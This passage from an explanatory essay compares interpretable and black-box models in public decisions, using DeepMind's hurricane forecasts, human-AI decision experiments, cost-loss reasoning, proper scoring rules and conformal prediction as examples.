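- the black box leads to treatment for 900 × 0.85 = 765 people.

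The black box would help more people only if doctors followed up more than about 92% of its correct alerts. Hatherley and colleagues therefore argue that always preferring accuracy can also be a lethal prejudice.

These rates are invented, and the reply shows only that such a reversal could happen. If the doctors' distrust is unjustified, training might remove it and do less harm than switching to a less accurate model. The loss of 30 patients also depends on the assumption that no readable model can match the black box, which Rudin would dispute for many medical records. But London and his critics agree that trials would settle a particular case. London wants trials that compare patients' outcomes under a new system with those under current practice, and these would also count the patients whose doctors ignored an alert.

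### A neural network that forecasts hurricanes

Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of the storm's centre and the strength of its winds up to five days ahead. Its forecasters have long relied on physics-based models, which run on supercomputers and solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Google DeepMind's model learned instead from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms.

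In March 2026, the Center published its comparison for 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives two kinds of average error. One is track error, the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Track error, 2025 | Atlantic, 2 days | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
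| Google DeepMind | 41 | 67 | 173 | 39 | 45 | 87 |
| Official forecast | 49 | 81 | 169 | 41 | 53 | 112 |
| European model (physics) | 65 | 103 | 175 | 54 | 71 | 136 |
| US regional hurricane model HFAI (physics) | 72 | 107 | 180 | 57 | 85 | 163 |
| US global model GFS (physics) | 79 | 129 | 362 | 55 | 78 | 159 |

Intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind speeds, in knots (1.85 km per hour each).

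| Intensity error, 2025 | Atlantic, 2 days | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 12.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| Official forecast | 13.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| European model (physics) | 24.3 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 18.6 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| US regional hurricane model HFAI (physics) | 15.5 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
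| US global model GFS (physics) | 20.2 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 15.3 | 17.1 | 18.5 |

Three days ahead in the Atlantic, DeepMind's track error was 18% lower than the official forecast's and about half the GFS's. Its lead over the official forecast disappeared at five days in the Atlantic but grew to 22% in the eastern Pacific. On intensity, it roughly matched the official forecast in the Atlantic and did worse in the eastern Pacific.

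The five-day figures come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same storms. The official forecast was also not a fully independent comparison, since the Center's forecasters had begun to consult AI models during the season.

The Center measures skill against CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that knows how past storms behaved and what the current storm has been doing, but nothing about the rest of the atmosphere:

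skill = 100% × (CLIPER5's error − forecast's error) / CLIPER5's error.

CLIPER5's Atlantic track error at three days was 294 nautical miles. Relative to that error, DeepMind had a skill of 77%, the official forecast 72% and the GFS 56%. CLIPER5's error was more than four times DeepMind's, a much larger gap than the point or two that often separates models of re-arrest, although someone could surely build a better simple model than CLIPER5.

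Nobody could work through all the calculations in a physics-based model, so these models are not readable in Rudin's sense either. They are closer to what Lipton calls decomposable, because their equations describe known processes. The Royal Statistical Society's *CCTF publish new explainer* (2025) mentions a concern that AI models cannot explain what causes the weather in this way.

DeepMind's advantage in forecasting hurricane tracks continued in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that its track forecasts up to 6 September were more accurate than those of every other publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. At five days, they were as much as 30% more accurate than the official forecast. DeepMind's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, while a weighted blend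 of several models was the most accurate.

### How forecasters work with it

James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, analysed the 2025 season and called DeepMind's model the best guidance of the year, but he also finds it unsettling. In Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), he compares AI models to a black box. Data goes in and a forecast comes out, but "you don't really know how it came up with that".

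The model is a black box even though Google DeepMind released its code and trained network for anyone to use in August 2026. It works with a grid of 28 km squares, about 100 times coarser than traditional models use for storm intensity. Many scientists had thought that accurate intensity forecasts needed fine detail, and how the model manages without it is an open research question, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

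In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that National Hurricane Center staff tested the AI models before using them for operational decisions and now consult them alongside physics-based ones. Because the two types work differently, they tend to make different errors, which helps forecasters see the range of possible outcomes. Hogsett wants experts to keep evaluating the models, and researchers are trying to find out why an AI model gives a particular answer.

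He also says the official forecast is more skilful than any single model, but in the Center's own figures for 2025, DeepMind had the smaller track error at most lead times in both oceans. Forecasters still add consistency, which average error does not measure. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the lowest overall track error, but its early forecasts jumped back and forth. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it settled on the right track sooner. Officials planning an evacuation need that consistency because they cannot easily reverse an order every six hours.

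Another AI model, the European weather centre's neural network, showed great promise in forecasting storm tracks in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. Its developers knew that it badly underestimated storm strength, and in August 2026 they added a correction to its output. When they applied the correction to storms from 2025, the intensity error fell by about two-thirds. They could measure and reduce the error without understanding how the network worked, because they could compare its forecasts with actual wind speeds.

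### Stating uncertainty without giving reasons

DeepMind's model produces many scenarios for each storm, which forecasters call an ensemble. If 300 out of 1,000 scenarios bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the model gives the town a 30% chance of such winds. In 2025 it produced 50 scenarios at a time, and in 2026 it produced 1,000. The larger ensemble matters for rare dangers because an event with a 1% chance would be missing from all 50 scenarios about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), but would almost certainly appear among 1,000.

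Adding more scenarios cannot correct a mistake they all share. Many scientists doubt whether AI ensembles capture the full uncertainty of the atmosphere, according to the Royal Statistical Society's explainer. DeepMind tested its probabilities on storms from 2023 and 2024, but the Center's comparison for 2025 covers only the average of the scenarios.

Forecasters can also measure uncertainty from past errors alone. On its maps, the Center draws a cone around a storm's expected path, using circles just large enough to contain two-thirds of its forecast errors from the previous five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles at three days and 200 at five. Anyone with a record of a black box's forecasts could draw a cone for it the same way.

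The Center checks human judgement in the same way. Its forecasters estimate how likely each area of disturbed weather is to become a tropical cyclone, without using a fixed formula. Cangialosi and colleagues compared 664 of these estimates for the Atlantic in 2025 with what happened. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but when forecasters gave a seven-day chance of 10% to 30%, cyclones formed more often than predicted.

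A black box can therefore give reliable uncertainty estimates without being interpretable. The town can judge from the 30% how worried to be, but not which feature of the atmosphere makes the storm likely to turn towards it.

### Why hurricanes are a favourable case

Several conditions help the Center trust a model that nobody fully understands. In 2025 it issued 538 forecasts for the two oceans, and it could check each one within days. A forecast doesn't change a storm's course, so although evacuation may change how many people die, it doesn't affect the measured track error. Forecasters can also compare the black box with other models, overrule it, and see how uncertain its forecasts are. These conditions hold much less well for some decisions governments make about people.

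| Condition | Hurricanes | Bail | Child welfare | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, quick feedback | Yes | Many cases, but slow outcomes and none for people kept in jail | Many cases, but abuse can stay hidden | New wars are rare |
| Outcome does not react to the forecast | Yes | No, because detention prevents the outcome | No, because the agency may step in | Often no, because governments and armed groups can respond |
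| Independent rival models | Yes | Possible, but often built on the same records | Possible, but often built on the same records | Yes, though they share some data |
| Expert review | Yes | Yes, but judges seldom learn if they were wrong | Yes, but with little feedback | Yes, but with few cases to learn from |
| Stated uncertainty | Yes | Possible | Possible | Possible |

An agency can arrange some of these conditions. It can require probabilities, commission a rival model, and give staff the time and authority to disagree. Feedback is harder to create. If a court jails everyone a model rates as dangerous, the test data cover only the people it released, and even a very large test may provide little evidence about the others.

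Reading a model is more valuable when testing is weak, because a reader may spot a pattern that can't be detected from the outcomes. Reading can't fully replace testing, though, because a caseworker or diplomat may have no knowledge as solid as the medical knowledge that exposed the asthma rule. An agency that can neither test a model properly nor recognise its mistakes by reading it has little basis for relying on the model.

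Even hurricane forecasters cannot assume that good results will continue. The Royal Statistical Society's explainer warns that AI models learn from past weather and may do worse when conditions move outside that range. It cites studies in which a physics-based model predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading AI systems. DeepMind predicted that Hurricane Melissa, the strongest storm ever to hit Jamaica, would reach the highest category, but one storm is not enough evidence that AI models can reliably predict extremes. Keeping the physics-based models running helps forecasters notice if the AI starts to fail.

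Bail and child welfare also differ from hurricanes in what the people affected need to know. People in a storm's path need to know where it is going, and few have any use for the forecaster's reasoning. A defendant in jail or a parent who may lose a child needs to know the reasons for the decision in order to dispute it, and even a black box with an excellent record would not provide those reasons.

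## Do people decide better with a model they can understand?

Rudin expects readable models to help the person making a decision as well as the person disputing it. Researchers have tested this expectation by giving people predictions from a model and varying how much they can see of how it works. The experiments measure three outcomes:

- Understanding: whether people can say what the model will predict, or which inputs it relies on most.
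- Trust: how far people follow the model's advice.
- Decision quality: how good their final judgements are.

People's understanding of a model, their trust in it and the quality of their decisions can each improve without the others improving. A school official may understand a model perfectly and still make a mistake by following it, or may distrust a model that is nearly always right.

### Are readable models easier to understand?

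In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) used two public policy tasks to study how well people understand models. In the first, a model uses the records of 1,044 Portuguese pupils to predict who will fail the final year of high school, so that schools can tutor up to a quarter of the pupils. In the second, a model uses 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors can decide which quarter of the houses to inspect.

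The researchers surveyed 168 people who worked in schools about the first task and 168 who worked in real estate about the second. Each person saw one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. The interpretable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula. The black box was a random forest, with or without charts from SHAP, which shows how much each input contributed to a prediction. For each model, participants had to work out what it would predict for a particular pupil or house, and then name the input that had the most influence on its predictions overall.

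On both questions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the black boxes and the interpretable models. Participants also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. The tree diagram misled many of them. They picked the input at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch as the most important, even though the researchers had told them which inputs mattered most. In the housing survey, 74 of the 76 people who saw the tree split almost evenly between three inputs, while 71 of the 84 who saw the linear regression chose the same one. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without knowing how it works, much as they can use a television.

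But everyone in this survey received a summary of how important each input was to the model, so the black boxes were not completely opaque. People who saw the random forest without SHAP had a table with darker shading for the more important inputs, which almost gives away the answer to the second question. Each person also answered only one question of each kind per model, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. The survey is better evidence that people can struggle to understand a model from a diagram or formula alone than that black boxes are easy to understand.

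Bell and colleagues also compared the models' precision, which is the share of the selected quarter that really were failing pupils or expensive houses.

| Model | Schools: accuracy | Schools: precision | Housing: accuracy | Housing: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest (black box, in survey) | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
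| Linear regression (in survey) | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree (in survey) | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

The best black box and the best interpretable model were within about one percentage point of each other on accuracy and tied on precision for schools. They differed clearly only on precision for housing, where the gap was seven percentage points. If assessors inspected 1,000 houses selected using XGBoost, they would find 850 expensive ones, compared with 780 using the decision tree. However, survey participants saw a random forest instead of XGBoost, and it was no more precise on housing than the tree. The study therefore does not show that any model clearly more precise than every interpretable one was also as easy to understand.

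### Mistakes that people missed in a visible formula

Bell and colleagues did not ask anyone to make a decision. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues measured all three outcomes in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model.

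The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had a model with eight. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. Another group had no model. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so differences between the groups with a model came from how it was presented. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

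People who saw the two-input formula were much better at guessing the model's predictions, by about 0.9 standard deviations (converted from the published test statistics). But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. Following it more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people using it.

The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who saw the formula could have worked out why, yet they corrected the prediction less than those who saw a black box. The difference was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical US levels. Both experiments also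 included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw a formula made larger errors on it than people who saw a black box, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

The researchers suspected that the formula took people's attention away from the apartment. In their third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw a model, and those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, some participants read a notice pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout. For them, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

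These experiments come close to testing Rudin's claim that people can combine a readable model with facts it leaves out. Participants could tell that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment, and the formula showed that the model ignored this. Most of the benefit she would expect did not appear, though a simple prompt removed the harm.

### Too much trust and too little

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond AI advice* that people frequently ignore accurate advice from AI and also over-rely on inaccurate advice. Either mistake can make a person and a model perform worse together than one would alone.

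A pooled analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, summarised by The Living Library, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Decision-making tasks were among those with losses. This is a demanding comparison, since an agency may not know in advance whether its staff or its model will do better. Staff using a model can do worse than the better of the two alone and still do better than they would without it.

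Explanations seem to add little to the benefit of AI advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled studies of people who received AI advice with explanations. These participants performed better than people with no support, but only slightly better than people who received the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

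An explanation may do harm by making bad advice more convincing. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed proposals for innovations. The research suggests that people can make worse decisions when an AI system explains its reasoning than when it only gives a recommendation.

Soldiers in a recent study, by contrast, were reluctant to rely on an algorithm. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a close replica of an AI system that a military uses to help choose targets, in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, participants were especially reluctant when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced this reluctance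 and led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

These results mainly concern trust. Being more willing to follow a targeting system is an improvement only if its recommendations are sound, and thinking more carefully does not guarantee a better decision. People may also behave differently in a war. A reader's comment on Schneier's page quotes the study as mentioning reports that operators of Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza, approved some suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

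How people are asked to use advice may matter more than how much of the model they can see. In a field experiment described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researcher encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Berger and colleagues recommend collecting the person's judgement and the AI's independently, then combining them. Like the third apartment experiment, this makes people think about the case before the model's answer can influence them.

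### Explanations that people would rather not see

An explanation can improve a decision only if the decision-maker reads it. The economist Alex Chan used a lending experiment to test whether people would look at explanations (Chan 2026, *Preference for Explainable AI*). Participants acted as loan officers, and their choices could determine whether a private US lender approved real $10,000 loans. An AI rated one of two unemployed borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. Many participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the rating. The registered plan was to recruit 2,500 people online for this part (Chan 2025, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*).

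Some explanations revealed that the AI had counted a borrower's race or sex against them. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the AI's recommendation, even though following it would have maximised the lender's profit. Overriding it gives up some expected repayment to avoid discrimination, so whether that was a better decision depends on the aim. It would count as a mistake if decisions were judged only on accuracy.

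Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Chan randomly assigned participants either a fixed $0.50 bonus or a $1 bonus that depended on repayment. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports that people in the second group were more likely to seek the predictions but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations. The difference nearly vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones. This suggests that participants were avoiding evidence of discrimination that might have made it harder to choose the profitable option, not just avoiding extra reading.

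A second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and profit. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid, and could pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment was the reason for the AI's high-risk rating. Chan then told some of them that the borrower had spent those two years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had a good reason to doubt the rating if it was based on the gap. But the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan walked them through the reasoning, by 23.7%.

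This result partly supports Rudin's argument about outside facts. The explanation helped people combine the AI's rating with information that they had and the AI lacked, and their predictions became more accurate, though they had not realised beforehand that it would help. Chan's participants saw SHAP explanations of a black box, so the experiment does not show whether people would also ignore a readable model. An agency could make a short points score harder to avoid by printing it on every case file, but staff with a reason to ignore it might still do so.

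### What weather forecasters ask for

Weather forecasters are a useful comparison with these participants because they use models every day and soon learn whether the predictions were right. For *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML* (2024), Wirz, Demuth and colleagues interviewed 29 US forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023. They described new forecasting products as AI to 17 of the forecasters, chosen at random, and initially avoided the term with the other 12. The label did not hurt the forecasters' opinion of the products, and it made some of them more enthusiastic. Some cared little about how developers had built a product and much more about how well its forecasts matched the weather.

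Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, looked more closely at 16 of these interviews, which concerned models for severe hail and storm type. Forecasters decided whether to trust a model over time, as they learned about its performance, training and inputs, and tried it out.

Forecasters in Norway described much the same process. Remes, Køltzow and colleagues (2026), in *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute*, held workshops with 50 of them in Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo. In Bergen and Oslo, the researchers asked what it would take to trust AI forecasts as much as those from physics-based models. The forecasters wanted:

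- systematic comparisons with both observations and the existing models, including case studies of extreme weather;
- a trial of at least 6 to 12 months, with the AI and the existing models running side by side;
- clear information about how developers had trained the model, on which data, and whether those data included extreme events;
- forecasts that were physically realistic and consistent with one another.

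This demand for transparency differs from Rudin's. A forecaster can know which storms a neural network learned from, and check that the winds and pressures it predicts are consistent with each other, without understanding how it calculates a forecast. The list helps explain why US forecasters could start relying on DeepMind's hurricane model before anyone fully understood it.

Interviews show what people think they need, which may differ from what improves their forecasts. In Norway, the people who develop and test the models also led the discussions, and Remes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the answers. Still, many of the strengths and weaknesses the forecasters described matched those in the institute's own tests. Long experience with quick feedback, which child welfare caseworkers seldom get, seems to have taught the forecasters when to trust a model.

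### Who needs to read the model?

Defenders of interpretability can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong people. Someone who spends a few minutes pricing apartments online is a poor substitute for an official who will use the same model for years. Bell and colleagues did recruit people from schools and real estate, but they acknowledge that these participants had nothing real at stake. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice* (2026), a review of recent research, argues that studies in this field have largely neglected realistic decisions.

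Experienced staff may also want things from a model that a short test can't measure. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) asked cost experts at a German car manufacturer to estimate what a new product would cost to make, a task like their normal work. The experts mostly preferred simpler models they could explain, even though a more complex one was more accurate. Hammann and Wouters point out that such experts have to defend their estimates to colleagues and adjust them as a design changes. However, the study did not measure whether the experts' estimates improved.

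Expertise does not resolve every objection, since the 228 people who reviewed innovation proposals were also experienced. Months of practice with a readable model might teach officials when to overrule it. A year-long trial in which only half of the caseworkers see the formula could test this.

The defenders' better argument is that people other than the decision-maker also need to understand the model. An auditor can spend weeks examining a whole model instead of judging one case at a time. Someone pricing an apartment can easily miss a weight of $350,000 per bathroom, but an auditor would look for weights like that. Doctors found the asthma pattern by reading the pneumonia model this way, before any hospital used it on patients. A defendant's lawyer has a strong incentive to find an error in a score, whereas Chan's loan officers sometimes had an incentive not to look. None of the experiments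 measured these benefits, because they all studied the person receiving the advice.

The evidence for these benefits consists mostly of individual cases, which are unlikely to include faults that readers overlooked. A fairer test would be to plant known faults in several models and count how many auditors find. Some auditors would get a readable model, and others would get a black box on which they could run as many test cases as they liked.

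An agency can show different things to different people. It could publish a readable model for auditors, lawyers and applicants, and ask its own staff to record their judgement of a case before they see the prediction. The prediction would come with a warning if the case is unusual, and staff could open the full model whenever they wanted to check it.

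## Why does a decision maker need calibrated probabilities?

A judge, caseworker or mayor may receive a prediction as a yes or no or as a probability, whether the model is interpretable or a black box. Having the probability matters most when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. A council that treats its roads on a mild night wastes some salt, but people may die if it leaves them untreated on an icy one. It can therefore make sense to treat the roads even when ice is unlikely, but the council needs to know how likely ice must be to justify treating them.

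### When protection is worth its cost

Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, and the harmful event has probability p. If the council acts, it pays C whatever happens. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, which means when

p > C/L.

If treating the roads costs $10,000 and prevents $100,000 of accidents when ice forms, a council should treat them whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this way of counting costs to 1922. Meteorologists still use it, for instance in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026).

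The rule needs the probability of the loss if nobody acts. The pneumonia model instead estimated the risk of death with the usual care, so even a perfectly calibrated version would have misled hospitals about asthmatic patients.

The rule also needs values for C and L. These may include deaths, or months in jail for someone who would have committed no crime, and a forecaster has no special authority to decide how much such harms should count. If the forecaster reports a probability, the official can make that judgement. A forecaster who reports only the more likely outcome has already made it by setting the cut-off at 50%, which is right only if C is half of L.

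Flores and colleagues show that accuracy, too, measures the harm from mistakes correctly only when a false alarm is exactly as bad as a missed event. In criminal sentencing, that would mean wrongful imprisonment is no worse than wrongful release. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no models, and more than half of the papers used it.

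### A hundred days of forecasts

In this invented example, protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10, so the threshold for protecting is a 10% risk. The risk is 5% on 80 of 100 days and 30% on the other 20. On average, four harmful events occur on the low-risk days and six on the high-risk days.

| Forecast | Accuracy (cut-off at 50%) | AUC | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likelier outcome, which is always "no" | 90% | 0.50 | 100 |
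| Calibrated probabilities (5% and 30%) | 90% | 0.72 | 60 |
| The same probabilities divided by four (1.25% and 7.5%) | 90% | 0.72 | 100 |

Someone who follows the "no" forecast never pays for protection and suffers ten losses of 10, for a total cost of 100. Someone who uses the calibrated probabilities pays 20 for protection on the 20 risky days and suffers four losses of 10 on the quiet days, for a total cost of 60. Rounding those probabilities to yes or no gives "no" every day, so the two forecasts have the same accuracy.

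Dividing every probability by four leaves the accuracy and the ranking of the days unchanged. But no day then reaches the 10% threshold, so nobody acts and the cost returns to 100.

A yes-or-no alert could also achieve the cost of 60 if the forecaster issued it whenever the risk exceeded 10%. It would be right on only 82% of days, so the more useful alert is the less accurate one. However, the alert suits only people with that threshold:

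| Cost of protection | Threshold | Best response to the probabilities | Cost with probabilities | Cost with the 10% alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | Act every day | 40 | 48 |
| 1 | 10% | Act on the 20 risky days | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 40% | Never act | 100 | 120 |

A hospital, a farmer and a road crew may act on the same public forecast at different thresholds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the true probability gives the lowest attainable expected cost at every cost-loss ratio.

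There are two good objections to insisting on calibration. The first is that an experienced user with a long record of forecasts and outcomes can correct a badly calibrated forecast. Someone who noticed that the event happened on 30% of the days forecast at 7.5% could lower the threshold to 2.5%. Flores and colleagues mention that choosing the best threshold for a miscalibrated model amounts to recalibrating it. But a newly elected mayor or a member of the public does not have the record needed to do this.

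Second, some agencies need only a ranking. A school with tutors for 20 pupils would choose the same 20 if all the probabilities were divided by four. Calibrated probabilities become useful when the school decides how many tutors are worth hiring.

Researchers often express a forecast's usefulness as its relative economic value, which is the money it saves as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. Both savings are measured against the cheaper of always acting and never acting, which each cost 100 in this example. A perfect forecast would cost 10, for protection on the ten days that need it. The calibrated forecast costs 60, so its value is (100 − 60)/(100 − 10), or 44%. The road icing paper calculates its values using whichever tested threshold turned out best at each cost-loss ratio. It notes that these values therefore show the most the forecasts could save, which may be more than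 a council would save with a threshold fixed in advance.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A forecaster needs a score that exposes the fault in the divided probabilities. The Brier score is the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. In the example, the calibrated forecast scores 0.080 and the divided one 0.091.

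The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score of a forecast p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. For an event with a 30% chance, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 30%, 0.30 for a forecast of 0%, and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

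Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, the honest forecast of 30% would have an expected penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 0% would have an expected penalty of only 0.30. A forecaster paid by that score would do best to forecast 0%. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

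The log score is also proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the event happens, a forecast of 30% scores 1.2, a forecast of 1% scores 4.6, and a forecast of 0% scores infinity.

All proper scores rank the true probabilities best, but Waghmare and Ziegel explain that these scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, however much data there is. The next table adds two forecasts to the example and a second user, whose protection costs 0.1 and whose threshold is therefore 1%.

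| Forecast on quiet / risky days | Brier score | Log score | Cost if protection costs 1 | Cost if protection costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 30% (calibrated) | 0.080 | 0.28 | 60 | 10 |
| 1.25% / 7.5% | 0.091 | 0.35 | 100 | 10 |
| 10% / 10% | 0.090 | 0.33 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1% / 30% | 0.082 | 0.40 | 60 | 42 |

The forecast in the last row is nearly as good as the calibrated one by the Brier score, but it is the worst of the four by the log score because it gives only a 0.1% chance to events that happen on 5% of quiet days. The log score better reflects the forecast's value to the user with cheap protection, since it leaves them exposed on 80 days when they should have acted.

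Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score is proportional to the average loss from a forecast's mistakes over all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1, weighted equally. The log score gives more weight to ratios near 0 and 1, where a small error in a probability can lead to a very large loss. Critics of the Brier score object that many ratios in the full range are implausible, since no doctor would wait for a 90% chance of cancer before ordering a biopsy. Flores and colleagues therefore propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

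For a quantity such as rainfall or inflation, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome y will be x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is x or less and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is thus the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. It is in the same units as the outcome, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error, according to *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021). Suppose a river is equally likely to peak at 2 or 4 metres. A point forecast of 3 metres scores 1 either way, while a forecast that gives each level a 50% chance scores 0.5.

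### Why calibration needs sharpness

In the example, a forecaster who says 10% every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast saves nobody any money. It lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are not concentrated on particular outcomes. A sharp forecast gives probabilities near 0% or 100% for yes-or-no events and narrow intervals for quantities.

*A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) notes that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Forecasters can therefore make a forecast sharper just by overstating their confidence, so they aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

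The Brier score rewards both. Its value in the example breaks down as follows:

- The event happens on 10% of days, so a forecaster who knows only this scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090.
- Separating quiet days from risky ones earns a reduction of 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.010, which brings the score to 0.080.
- Dividing the probabilities by four adds a penalty of 0.8 × (0.0125 − 0.05)² + 0.2 × (0.075 − 0.30)² ≈ 0.011, which raises the score to 0.091.

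In this case, poor calibration costs slightly more than the forecaster gained by telling the days apart.

### Ensembles and Bayesian models

DeepMind's hurricane probabilities come from an ensemble of scenarios. Developers can also build an ensemble by training several neural networks from different random starting points. The prediction interval widens where their predictions differ, so this method helps only if the networks make different errors.

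A Bayesian model starts with a probability for each candidate model, called the prior, and updates it using the data. The forecast is then an average over the candidates:

P(outcome) = Σ P(outcome | model h) × P(model h | data).

Suppose three candidate models predict a flood with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%, and the probabilities that each model is correct, given the data, are 50%, 30% and 20%. The forecast is the weighted average, 5% + 6% + 12% = 23%. Real Bayesian models average over infinitely many candidates. In a Gaussian process, the candidates are curves, and intervals usually widen away from past cases because many different curves remain plausible there. How quickly they widen depends on assumptions the analyst makes in advance.

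### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes any model, including a black box, and uses its past errors to build intervals. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the common version. For an assessor who wants a 90% interval for house prices, it works like this:

1. Fit the model to some past sales and set aside others, say 99, for calibration.
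2. Predict the price of each of the 99 houses and record the size of the error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Say it is $40,000.
4. For a new house, report the prediction plus or minus $40,000. If the model predicts $500,000, the interval is $460,000 to $540,000.

In general, with n calibration cases and an accepted failure rate α, the analyst takes the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The interval then satisfies

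P(outcome lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new house is like the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This holds even for a poor model, which has larger errors and therefore wider intervals.

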